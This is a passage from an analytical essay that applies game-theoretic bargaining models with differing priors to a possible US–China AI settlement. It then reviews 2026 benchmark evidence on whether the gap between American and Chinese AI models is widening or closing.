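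Fey and Ramsay are right that a difference in priors needs an explanation, and a model that assumes the difference doesn't explain it. But two governments can still have different priors when we lack a good explanation for the difference. Even if experience shaped each government's outlook, the other may not accept that outlook as evidence.

### Biased forecasts

One psychological explanation is self-serving bias, people's tendency to judge the strength of their own case too favourably. Yildiz cites a large body of evidence that this bias and general optimism are common. He cites research, including work from the 1990s by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, for the finding that even experienced negotiators are biased.

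Fey and Ramsay (2007) prove that any game between players who share a prior but process information badly has an equivalent game between rational players with different priors, and vice versa. It may therefore not matter, for predicting whether two governments will settle, whether they are biased or have different priors. The strength of the bias does matter, because the theorem still holds under milder kinds of bias.

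Bias doesn't fully explain why negotiations fail. Yildiz reports that disputes settle more often under final-offer arbitration, where the arbitrator must choose one side's proposal, than under conventional arbitration, where the arbitrator can choose any outcome. Yildiz cites a 1989 argument by Farber and Bazerman that optimism alone cannot account for this difference. Governments forecasting a technology also differ greatly from litigants and wage negotiators. They have analysts who can challenge a hopeful forecast, although officials may prefer analysts who supply one.

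### Hidden facts or different theories of AI

Both kinds of disagreement are plausible for AI. Each government can find out more about its own country's unreleased models and chip stocks than about its rival's, so Fey and Ramsay's reasoning should partly apply here. If Beijing turned down terms that looked generous on the public evidence, Washington should consider it more likely that Chinese chips were better than it had thought, though Beijing might be bluffing or have other reasons to refuse.

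These hidden facts are mostly about the present, though, and many will come out as companies release their models. A forecast for the next five or ten years depends more on what drives progress. Governments have to judge how far better algorithms can make up for a shortage of compute, how quickly new methods spread from the leader to its followers, and whether AI systems that help build their successors might let the leader pull away. Two governments could share all their files and still disagree on these questions. Disagreement over long-range forecasts therefore seems to come more from different theories than from hidden facts, which probably matter more for forecasts of the next year or so.

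A company that has done very large training runs in secret may have learned something about what drives progress, and sharing those results could bring the two governments' theories of AI progress somewhat closer together. Only later events can settle the remaining disagreement, and each government may expect those events to prove it right.

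## When does disagreement about future power delay a deal, and when does it not?

The no-deal condition in the worked example treats bargaining as a single choice between settling now and racing to the end. But Washington and Beijing can keep talking for years, and each may hope to get better terms later. *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) proves that even when both sides are optimistic, they can have good reason to settle at once, provided their optimism lasts long enough and they learn nothing along the way.

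### Why lasting optimism can bring a quick deal

In Yildiz's model, two players divide a dollar. In each round, chance picks one of them to propose a division. If the other refuses, the dollar shrinks and they try again. Proposing is an advantage, because the other player will accept a little less to avoid the cost of another round. A player's bargaining power is therefore its chance of making the offers. The players may disagree about these chances, and each knows what the other believes. If player 1 thinks it has a chance *p*1 of making the offer in some later round, and player 2 puts its own chance at *p*2, their optimism about that round is

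*y* = *p*1 + *p*2 − 1

This looks like the excess in the AI example, but it measures optimism about power in a later round of talks rather than about shares of the prize.

Suppose that each refusal destroys 30% of what is left, and that each player is certain it will make all the later offers. If there are only two rounds, the players can divide 100 cents today or 70 cents tomorrow. Tomorrow's proposer can take all 70 cents, since a refusal would leave both players with nothing. Each player expects to be that proposer and won't accept less than 70 cents today. Settling today would therefore take 140 cents, and there are only 100, so they wait.

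With four rounds, the amounts are 100, 70, 49 and 34.3 cents, and the result changes. It is easiest to work backwards:

- In the fourth round, the proposer takes all 34.3 cents.
- In the third round, each player expects 34.3 cents from waiting. That makes 68.6 cents in total, but there are only 49 to divide, so they don't agree.
- In the second round, both players know that a refusal now means waiting until the fourth round. They still want 34.3 cents each, but now there are 70 cents to divide. The proposer offers 34.3 and keeps 35.7.
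- In the first round, each player is sure that it would be the proposer in the second, so each expects 35.7 cents from waiting. That makes 71.4 cents in total, and there is a whole dollar to divide. They settle at once.

The players are as optimistic as they can be in both versions. But in the longer one, their confidence about the last round leaves very little to gain from proposing in the second, so they have hardly any reason to wait for it.

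Yildiz gives a general equation for what a player expects to get from bargaining:

*V*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) × *R*(*t*) + *δ* × E[*V*(*t* + 1)]

Here *V*(*t*) is the player's expected payoff at the start of round *t*, and *p*(*t*) is the probability it assigns to making the offer in that round. *R*(*t*) is the proposer's bonus, which is whatever remains of the prize after both players get as much as they expect from waiting. If nothing remains, the bonus is zero and there is no deal. The last term is the payoff the player itself expects from the next round onwards, multiplied by *δ*, which is how much a dollar in the next round is worth now.

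When the players can agree in round *t*, their expected payoffs add up to 1 + *y* × *R*(*t*). Optimism about power, *y*, therefore makes them optimistic about their shares only to the extent that there is a bonus, *R*(*t*), to win. Suppose waiting a round reduces the prize's value by 5%, and the players' expectations for the next round add up to at least the whole prize. The bonus is then at most 0.05, so even the most optimistic players expect a combined payoff of no more than 1.05. One round earlier, that payoff is worth slightly less than the whole prize, so they can settle then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, as long as the players remain optimistic.

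The result covers only optimism about shares in a future agreement. A player may instead be optimistic about something it can take without the other's consent. Yildiz gives an example in which each player is sure that it could walk away tomorrow with something worth more than half of today's dollar, so they cannot agree today, however many rounds remain.

A government that expects to win the AI race outright and never need a deal is in that position, and the static condition still applies to it. The theorem applies to a government that expects to sign eventually and hopes for better terms. Whether lasting disagreement blocks an AI settlement therefore depends partly on whether each government sees racing as a substitute for a deal or as a way to get better terms.

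### Waiting to persuade

The players in that model never change their minds. When players can learn, as in Yildiz's *Waiting to Persuade* (2004), delay returns. A player who believes it is strong must also believe that events will probably show this, so it waits for the other player to see them and lower its demands. The other player waits for the same reason.

In this model, the players learn about their bargaining power by watching who gets to make the offers. Suppose each starts with a belief as firm as if it had already seen ten offers and made eight of them itself. Each then puts its own chance of making the next offer at 0.8. Their optimism, the amount by which these two chances sum to more than 1, is 0.6. New offers shift the estimates a lot at first and less later. After *t* rounds, optimism has fallen to 6/(*t* + 10).

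If each round of waiting shrinks the prize by 1%, the players in the model reach a deal after 11 rounds, with about 10% of the prize gone. Their optimism is still about 0.29 at that point. It would take 584 rounds to fall to about 0.01, the level Yildiz treats as negligible in this case. They settle because they are now learning so slowly that one more round would reduce their optimism by only about 0.013, too little to justify the wait.

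Firmer beliefs can remove the delay. If each player started as if it had already seen 100 offers and made 80 of them, both would be just as optimistic at the start but would agree at once, because neither could hope to change the other's mind soon enough to make waiting worthwhile.

Both players know from the beginning when they will settle, but not on what terms. The terms depend on evidence that arrives in the meantime, and each player expects that evidence to be favourable, so they can't agree to settle earlier. In his later survey, Yildiz calculates that this kind of waiting can waste about 17% of the prize.

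The theory has some support from lawsuits. Yildiz describes work by Yasutora Watanabe, who fitted a similar model to malpractice cases in Florida from 1985 to 1999. Watanabe estimated that plaintiffs initially put their chance of winning in court at 96% on average, while defendants put the plaintiffs' chance at 30%. The estimated true frequency was about 50%. The model predicted an average of 6.6 quarters between filing and settlement, and the actual average was 7.4. The fit is good, but Watanabe inferred these beliefs by fitting the model to the data, so they are not independent evidence that the parties were so optimistic.

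Surveys find a smaller bias. *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) cites one in which highly experienced American lawyers put their chance of reaching their own minimum goal for a case at 63% on average, and 55% of them reached it. Their estimates ranged from about 20% to 90%, but the success rate was around 50% at most levels of confidence. The more confident lawyers therefore don't seem to have known more, which fits models with different priors better than models with private information.

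Vasserman and Yildiz study lawsuits in which a single piece of evidence, such as an internal memo, would reveal how the judge will rule. Parties with little optimism may settle immediately. More optimistic parties wait for the evidence and settle as soon as it appears. If it doesn't appear, they settle just before the trial, except for the most optimistic, who go to trial. Because the prospect of evidence can itself delay a deal, Vasserman and Yildiz recommend scheduling the period for collecting it early in the negotiations.

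### Waiting for strength that will last

Optimistic parties may also wait because they expect bargaining power to become more durable. In Yildiz's 2003 model, power in one round has no effect on power in the next, so a party that holds it gains only that round's bonus. Simsek and Yildiz (2016), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, assume that power stays the same until an important event changes it. Both parties can see who is stronger today and agree on how often such events happen, but each expects the next one to favour it.

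In their example, Ann and Bob are bargaining over a dollar and know that their bargaining power will be permanently fixed after a certain date. Each expects to have 3/4 of the power from then on, so their optimism is 3/4 + 3/4 − 1 = 1/2. Once the date arrives, they have nothing more to wait for and will divide the dollar according to their power. Each therefore expects to get 3/4 of a dollar by waiting.

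If a dollar on that date is worth 2/3 of a dollar today, waiting is worth 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of the prize to each of them, and they can agree on an even split now. If it is worth more than 2/3, each demands more than half today, and no division satisfies both. If it is worth 0.9, each wants at least 67.5 cents. The most they can lose by waiting is a third of the prize, since they would settle early if they stood to lose more.

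How much today's power matters in a deal depends on how long it will last. In a steady environment, Simsek and Yildiz find that current power has a weight of

*ρ* / (*ρ* + 1 + *y*)

in each player's share, where *ρ* is the yearly discount rate divided by the average number of power-changing events per year. The rest of the share depends on what the players expect in the long run. With a 10% discount rate and optimism of 1/2, current power has a weight of 57% if such events happen once every twenty years, but only 6% if they happen every year. The players settle at once in both cases. They delay when power is about to become sufficiently more durable, because each then hopes to be the stronger one when that happens.

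Elections often have this effect because their results are uncertain beforehand and last for years. Simsek and Yildiz mention that House Republicans were reluctant to negotiate over tax cuts in late 1999, after President Clinton had vetoed their first proposal, because they hoped to win back the presidency. Republicans won it and passed a sweeping tax cut in 2001. In their model, delays are longer before elections that are more likely to change who holds power. When everyone expects a landslide, the parties have little room for optimism and so no reason to wait.

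Deadlines can delay a deal in a similar way. Shortly before talks have to end, bargaining power is unlikely to change again in the time left, so it is durable in practice. Parties who are optimistic about their power at that point therefore hold out until the last moment. *Durable Bargaining Power and Stochastic Deadlines* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2009) points out that a firm deadline can cause the delay it was supposed to prevent. The paper suggests that a less certain date may help, though the deadline may then arrive while the parties are still waiting to agree.

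The evidence from Congress is suggestive but weak. Simsek and Yildiz cite research by David Mayhew, who found that between 1947 and 1990 Congress passed 25% fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after. They extended this work to the 30 Congresses from 1953 to 2012 to see whether gridlock is worse when the sitting president cannot run again. Congresses in years 7–8 of a presidency passed 37% fewer important laws than those in years 1–2. Congresses in years 3–4, when the president could still run again, passed 14% fewer than those in years 5–6.

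The model predicts this pattern, but the results are not statistically significant. Thirty Congresses divided into four groups make a small sample, and the comparison leaves out many other influences on legislation. Politicians may also delay a bill because they fear how voters will react to it, even if they are not optimistic about the election.

### Model releases and lasting leads in AI

None of these papers is about AI, but both reasons for waiting could apply to US–China talks. AI companies release new models frequently, and each release gives both governments some evidence about the gap. If Washington expects the gap to widen, it should also expect new releases to show this and make Beijing more willing to compromise. Beijing may instead expect the gap to narrow and new releases to make Washington more willing to compromise. Each could then decide to wait, expecting another year of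 releases to persuade the other side more than its diplomats can.

By this logic, the governments might settle while they still disagree. If the gap in benchmark points barely moved over a long run of releases, each new release would change their forecasts less, and they would have less reason to wait for the next one. In Yildiz's model, learning slows because the players are estimating a fixed quantity. AI progress may be less predictable, since a new training method could make past releases a poor guide to the future. Both governments would then have a lot to learn again, and a good time for a deal could pass before the disagreement is resolved.

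A government that waits in order to persuade the other side must also have some confidence that the other side will learn from new evidence. In Fey and Ramsay's example of the new weapon, two countries disagreed more after receiving the same news. If Washington thinks Beijing will interpret every new AI model as a sign that China is catching up, it has little reason to wait for Beijing to change its mind. It might still wait because it expects to gain a lasting lead.

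*On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how such a lead could arise. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive most likely in 2026–2027. If China could not get the millions of chips needed to build it, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. This temporary lead might become durable because AI systems can eventually help make even smarter ones, but Amodei says it is unclear whether the lead would last.

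The essay also describes how China could come out ahead. Amodei thinks that if both countries had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to its military uses. Together with China's industrial base, this could give it a commanding lead. The essay is an argument for export controls and doesn't discuss whether to delay a settlement. But a government that expects its own side to come out ahead has a reason to wait, much like a party that expects to win the next election.

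In the worked example, the United States expected 0.8 of the prize and China expected 0.5. Suppose instead that these are the shares each expects from a deal signed after one country's lead has become permanent. They add up to 1.3, so the two governments will refuse to settle now if the prize will then be worth more than 1/1.3, or about 77%, of its value today. If the prize shrinks by 5% for each year they wait, they will refuse throughout the last five years before the lead becomes permanent. If it shrinks by 20% a year, they will refuse only in the last year. At either rate, a lead that would become permanent in twenty years would not prevent a deal now. A deal is therefore harder to reach when the governments believe a permanent lead is near.

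Unlike an election, this event has no set date. That may not matter much, since Simsek and Yildiz show that parties can also wait for an increase in the durability of power that comes at a random time, provided both think it likely enough. It matters more if only one government believes that leads can last. Washington might be waiting for its lead to become permanent, while Beijing expects to be able to catch up afterwards. The election model doesn't cover this case, because in that model the parties agree on how durable power will be.

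After an election, the losing party usually still has some votes, so the winners may need to bargain with it. But a country with a permanent lead in AI might be able to take what it wanted without an agreement. The optimism would then be about an outside option, meaning what a government could get without a deal, and the governments might never settle. If they planned to settle just before one of them gained such a lead, they would have to recognise in time that it was about to happen.

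Under the election model, the wait could also end if one country's eventual victory came to look as certain as the result of a landslide election. The other country would then find it hard to stay optimistic, and the two could settle early on terms that favoured the expected winner.

### What the models leave out

In these models, bargaining power changes for reasons outside the players' control. In an AI race, both governments try to change it while they wait. The United States can tighten its export controls, and China can put more money into making its own chips. These efforts make waiting more expensive, which should favour a deal. But they also let each government hope to make its own forecast come true, and the models can't be used to tell which effect is larger.

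The models also assume that the terms of a deal don't affect later bargaining power, but the terms of international agreements often do. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models a foreign power that offers a deal to another country's leader before that country's voters choose between a dovish and a hawkish candidate. The terms influence how people vote, and so who will negotiate next time. The paper's example is the Iran nuclear deal. The negotiations and the later American withdrawal strengthened Iran's hardliners, and in 2021 Iranians elected Ebrahim Raisi, who demanded more sanctions relief as a condition for reviving the agreement.

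An AI settlement could affect later power more directly, for instance if it included chip sales to China. A pause in frontier development would stop much of the race that the two governments disagree about. It would also stop the release of new AI models that each government expects to prove it right. A confident government may see losing that evidence as a drawback of the deal, and none of these bargaining models accounts for this.

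With more than two parties, even steady optimism can cause delay. Yildiz reports a result by Nageeb Ali in which periods when a deal is possible alternate with periods when it is not, though delays become very short if the parties can make offers frequently. This could matter if American allies that make chip equipment also had to agree to the terms.

Finally, the players in Yildiz's models know each other's beliefs, but governments have to infer them from speeches and policies. A player gets a better deal if others believe it is optimistic, so Yildiz expects players to try to build a reputation for being confident and hard to persuade. Officials in Washington and Beijing therefore have a motive to sound more certain about the future of the AI gap than they are.

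## Is the gap between American and Chinese AI widening or closing?

Waiting to persuade a rival makes sense only if new evidence will favour one forecast over the other. In 2026, each government could cite evidence for its own forecast. From spring to October, most public measures showed Chinese models catching up. In November, American companies advanced the frontier faster than the earlier trend, and a new US rule threatened to slow their Chinese competitors. Estimates of the gap at any one time also differ, because the measures count different things.

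### Months behind on a common scale

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each benchmark, it fits a curve that links a model's ECI to its expected score. Harder benchmarks can distinguish between new models after older benchmarks have become too easy, so the index can compare models released years apart. Epoch set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

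Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

Newer scores suggest a shorter lag. The table uses the version of the index that Epoch AI published in September 2026. Each row is a Chinese model that was China's best when it was released. The gap is the difference in points between that model and the best American model that day, and the lag is the time since an American model first beat its score.

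| Chinese model | Release | ECI | Gap (points) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | April 2026 | 151.0 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | May 2026 | 153.6 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

From December to May, the gap shrank when measured in months but grew when measured in points, so people could cite the same table to argue that China was catching up or falling behind. The answer also depends on the starting date. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was only about 3 points behind the best American model, a smaller gap than Kimi K3's.

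These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and at the recent pace of progress the American frontier takes more than four months to advance that far. The lag also depends on how one measures it. Kimi K3 came out 4.4 months after the first American model with a higher score, but 5.3 months after the latest American record-holder with a lower score.

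The frontier also moves in jumps, which can make a small difference in score look like a long delay. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026 with a score of 149.2, was eight and a half months behind by the table's method. Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored less than 2 points higher but was only five months behind. The lags differ by more than three months because the American record barely moved between August and November 2025.

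The American record has since risen a long way. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, at the upper edge of the range Epoch's trend predicted for that date. Kimi K3 is almost 17 points lower, but that comparison is unfair to China, which has released several strong models since July.

### Eight months, according to the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It also found that the American frontier had usually led the Chinese one by roughly that much.

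CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds. On a task that the Chinese model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

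The Commerce Department also runs the export controls, so it has a stake in whether China seems far behind. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and its finding agrees with Epoch's. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, and the two models are less than a point apart on Epoch's index.

CAISI's estimate of the gap had fallen by the summer. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared that model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February, a lag of four months.

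Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar improvement in narrow cybersecurity skills when it compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with leading closed models. On 70 tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The lag was somewhat longer on tasks that take many steps.

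### Gaps of a few per cent

The smallest published estimates of the gap are expressed as percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026). The figure comes from a leaderboard site where users see answers from two unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. The site turns these choices into chess-style ratings.

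A percentage difference between such ratings means very little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If the top models have ratings of about 1,500, a 2.7% gap is roughly 40 points, and the better model should win about 56% of the votes between them. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the gap to about 1.6% without changing any model's chance of winning. The votes also depend on which questions people ask, and many of those are easy for both models.

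Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, publishes another widely quoted series on the gap. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the Chinese shortfall averaged 10–15% over the year before June 2026, then fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. It was about 3% after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Neither article explains how Bloomberg calculates the percentage, although the first mentions LiveBench, a public ranking of language models. The 3% figure, from October, also predates Claude Fable 5.2.

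If the gap is measured as a percentage difference in test scores, it will shrink as both countries' models get close to full marks. Suppose an American model scores 90 out of 100 and a Chinese one scores 3% less, about 87. The Chinese model then fails about 13 tasks for every 10 the American one fails, which matters a great deal to someone who needs a long job done without errors.

The series is still some evidence of catching up. The shortfall fell by two thirds between May and October, and Bloomberg presumably used much the same method each month, so the trend is easier to trust than the size of the shortfall in any one month.

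### One model, several gaps

Measures of the gap can diverge widely, as they did for Kimi K3. When it came out in July 2026, it beat the leading American models at building web interfaces in a test by the evaluation site Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It was 5 points behind on Epoch's index and far behind on difficult cyberattacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29.

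This is partly because some tests have become too easy to separate the models. On CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged about 96% and GPT-5.5 about 98%. CAISI also tested them on a set of hacking challenges, a set of abstract puzzles and a private benchmark called PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. On those three, DeepSeek averaged 41% and GPT-5.5 averaged 76%, a gap of 35 percentage points, compared with about 2 on the mathematics benchmarks.

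Very hard tests can exaggerate a gap too. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of professional tax work, an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the marking criteria. The best American model passed 10.8% of its attempts and the best Chinese model passed 1.6%. The ratio is almost seven to one, but every model failed most of its attempts, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than the best Chinese model. When scores are this low, a modest improvement could remove most of the difference.

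The size of the gap also depends on who chooses the tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the American frontier, compared with eight on CAISI's. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Anthropic's recent Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 models. On PortBench, whose tasks are not public, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Developers can prepare for a public test, sometimes unintentionally, because its questions end up in their training data. American companies can do this too, but Chinese models have tended to fare worse on private tests.

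Comparisons of public models leave out the models that companies have not released. In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on the Chrome exploits, and GPT-5.5, the best publicly available American model in the comparison, scored 41%. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been offered only to selected organisations, scored 57%. Including it almost doubles the American lead. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, and outsiders can't easily tell how good either country's unreleased models are.

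The gap also looks different when measured by cost. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found the Chinese model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. China Daily reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model in the 30 days to early October on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. A business that wants cheap routine work may find no gap, or one in China's favour, while a government worried about cyberattacks or new weapons will care more about the hardest task that any model can do.

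### How much Chinese ability comes from American models?

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It costs less and needs less compute than developing the same abilities independently. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that the growing use of distillation in China could weaken the effect of American chip controls.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could help explain why Kimi K3 is so uneven. A developer that trains on another model's answers will gain most in areas where it can collect many good ones, such as ordinary coding. American companies restrict help with cyberattacks, so there are fewer answers to copy in that area. The unevenness is only circumstantial evidence of distillation, since a company that put less effort into cybersecurity would get similar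 results.

A forecast of the gap depends as much on where Chinese capabilities come from as on how advanced they are. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part, built on domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. They ask what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. If Chinese companies mostly learn from American models, they would slow down too, and part of the gap would remain. If their progress is home-grown, they would catch up with the American companies and then overtake them.

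A Chinese company that copies each new American model five months later will stay five months behind, and so will one that does its own research at the American pace but started five months later. The two cases can look alike for as long as the Americans keep advancing. Only a change in conditions, such as an American slowdown or a successful effort to stop distillation, can distinguish them.

### Steady in months, wider in points

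A lag in months can be converted to points by multiplying it by the speed of the leader. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a lag of seven months is worth

14 × 7/12 ≈ 8 points

If progress doubled to 28 points a year while the lag stayed at seven months, the gap in points would also double, to about 16.

Faster progress has once before increased the gap that a given lag produces. Before companies began training models to reason at length before answering, the frontier rose by only about 6 points a year, so a seven-month lag meant a gap of 3.5 points. With reasoning models, the same lag meant a gap of 8 points. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and estimates it at 90%.

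It may be happening again. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 five months later, a rate of almost 28 points a year. Two models are a weak basis for a trend, and Epoch revises old scores by a point or two as new test results come in, but the doubling in the example is no longer far-fetched.

The conversion between months and points is only approximate over short periods. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months and 8 points on average, but at 14 points a year, four months would equal less than 5 points. The frontier rises in jumps, so a follower can still be well behind a leading model a few months after that model's release.

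China could catch up in months but fall further behind in points if American progress sped up. For example, if the lag shrank from seven months to five while the pace of American progress doubled, the gap would grow from 8 points to almost 12. An official in Beijing who said China was catching up and one in Washington who said the American lead in points had never been larger would then both be right.

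Whether months or points are the better unit depends on what the lead is for. Months measure how long an advantage lasts before the other side matches it, which is what matters to a company selling access to a model or to an army that needs a year to put a new system into use. Points come closer to measuring what the leader can do today that the follower cannot. If a model becomes able to find flaws in almost any software, sole possession of it for even a few months could be very valuable, and a steady lag in months would do little to reassure the country without it.

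Suppose instead that only the leader speeds up. The lag starts at seven months, American progress doubles from 14 to 28 points a year, and Chinese progress stays at 14. After one year, both measures show the gap widening, but the gap in points has grown from about 8 to about 22, while the lag has grown only from seven months to nine and a half.

### Why the gap might widen

The main reason to expect a wider gap is compute. In November 2026, Epoch estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch also noted that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that Huawei's best chips use more energy for the same work. Single sites are an imperfect guide to national capacity, because a company can spread its work over several data centres, but with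 a ratio of 14 to 1 the national totals are unlikely to be close.

Chinese companies have partly made up for this by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for much of that access. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the companies, reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the model is late, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking distillation. The new rule could delay it until 2027.

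Less frequent releases widen the gap even if each new model comes as close to the frontier as before. Between releases, a company's best model does not improve, while the frontier advances by about 7 points every six months. A company four months behind on release day is ten months behind just before its next release if releases are six months apart, and 16 months if they are a year apart. China's overall lag would grow less than any one company's, because several firms release models at different times. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

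AI systems that help to build their successors could widen the gap further. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. If this speeds up research, the companies with the best models and the most chips to run them on will gain most. Only the leader would then speed up. China would also find the leader's progress harder to copy, since a company can use a model for its own research for months before anyone outside sees it.

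One weakness in this argument is that Chinese companies also use AI in their research, and a model that is five months behind may be nearly as useful for writing experimental code. The leader pulls away only if its model's extra ability makes a large difference to research and the results don't leak quickly.

### Why the gap might close

The case for a closing gap is that the American lead in compute has mattered less than its size would suggest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer with a fourteenth of the leader's compute could reproduce the leader's current model in about 18 months, if it had access to all the improvements made in the meantime. The measured lags are much shorter, so either American companies put far less than their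 full capacity into any single model, or Chinese companies have found other ways to make up the difference.

The two forecasts differ on what the other ways are. If they are distillation and rented Nvidia chips, the measures of November 2026 threaten both, and the lag should grow towards what the difference in compute implies. If they are mostly good engineering, the lag should stay short. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released in late November, is some evidence for the engineering explanation. The model has 750 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Z.ai says that a new design lets it perform as well as models three or four times as large.

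Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. This supports the Chinese case, because algorithms spread more easily than chips. But Kaplan also thinks that compute may be the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to find better algorithms. If he is right, a follower with few chips could keep up only by learning the algorithms others had found.

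Chinese chips are also improving. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode. This frees other chips for training, but it doesn't show that China can do without Nvidia, because answering users' questions is less demanding than training a frontier model. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that domestic chips often use different software systems and that developers lose time adapting their models to each one.

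China also has plenty of electricity, according to Epoch's analysis of Horinger. For now, because China is short of chips, this mostly lets it run less efficient ones. The electricity would matter more if Chinese factories could produce chips in large numbers while American data centres were waiting for power.

Finally, China has many capable developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. The four models in the table above came from three companies. Most of China's leading developers publish their models' weights, so each can study and build on the others' work, and the failure of one company matters less. However, American companies can study these models too, while Chinese companies can't do the same with closed American models. Having many companies also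 has a drawback when chips are scarce, because each company gets fewer of them.

Chinese experts disagree about how much of the gap China has closed. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that the gap had shrunk from two or three years to two or three months. In the same article, Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, said that China still had to catch up in advanced chips and basic model design.

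### What 2027 could show

The next year should provide better evidence than the last one, because the new American restrictions change the conditions under which Chinese companies have kept up. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. On that schedule, the next is due in January 2027. A release then would suggest that losing overseas compute hurts Moonshot less than it feared, or that it kept some access to that compute. If nothing comes before the summer, the restrictions are probably working. GLM-5.5 offers a similar test in the first quarter.

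A more general test is when a Chinese model reaches Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 on Epoch's index. If the lag is still between four and five months, as it was for Kimi K3, that should happen around late March 2027. With the older average lag of seven months, it would happen in June. If Chinese models improve by 14 points a year from Kimi K3's level, they won't reach 174 until September, more than ten months after Claude Fable 5.2.

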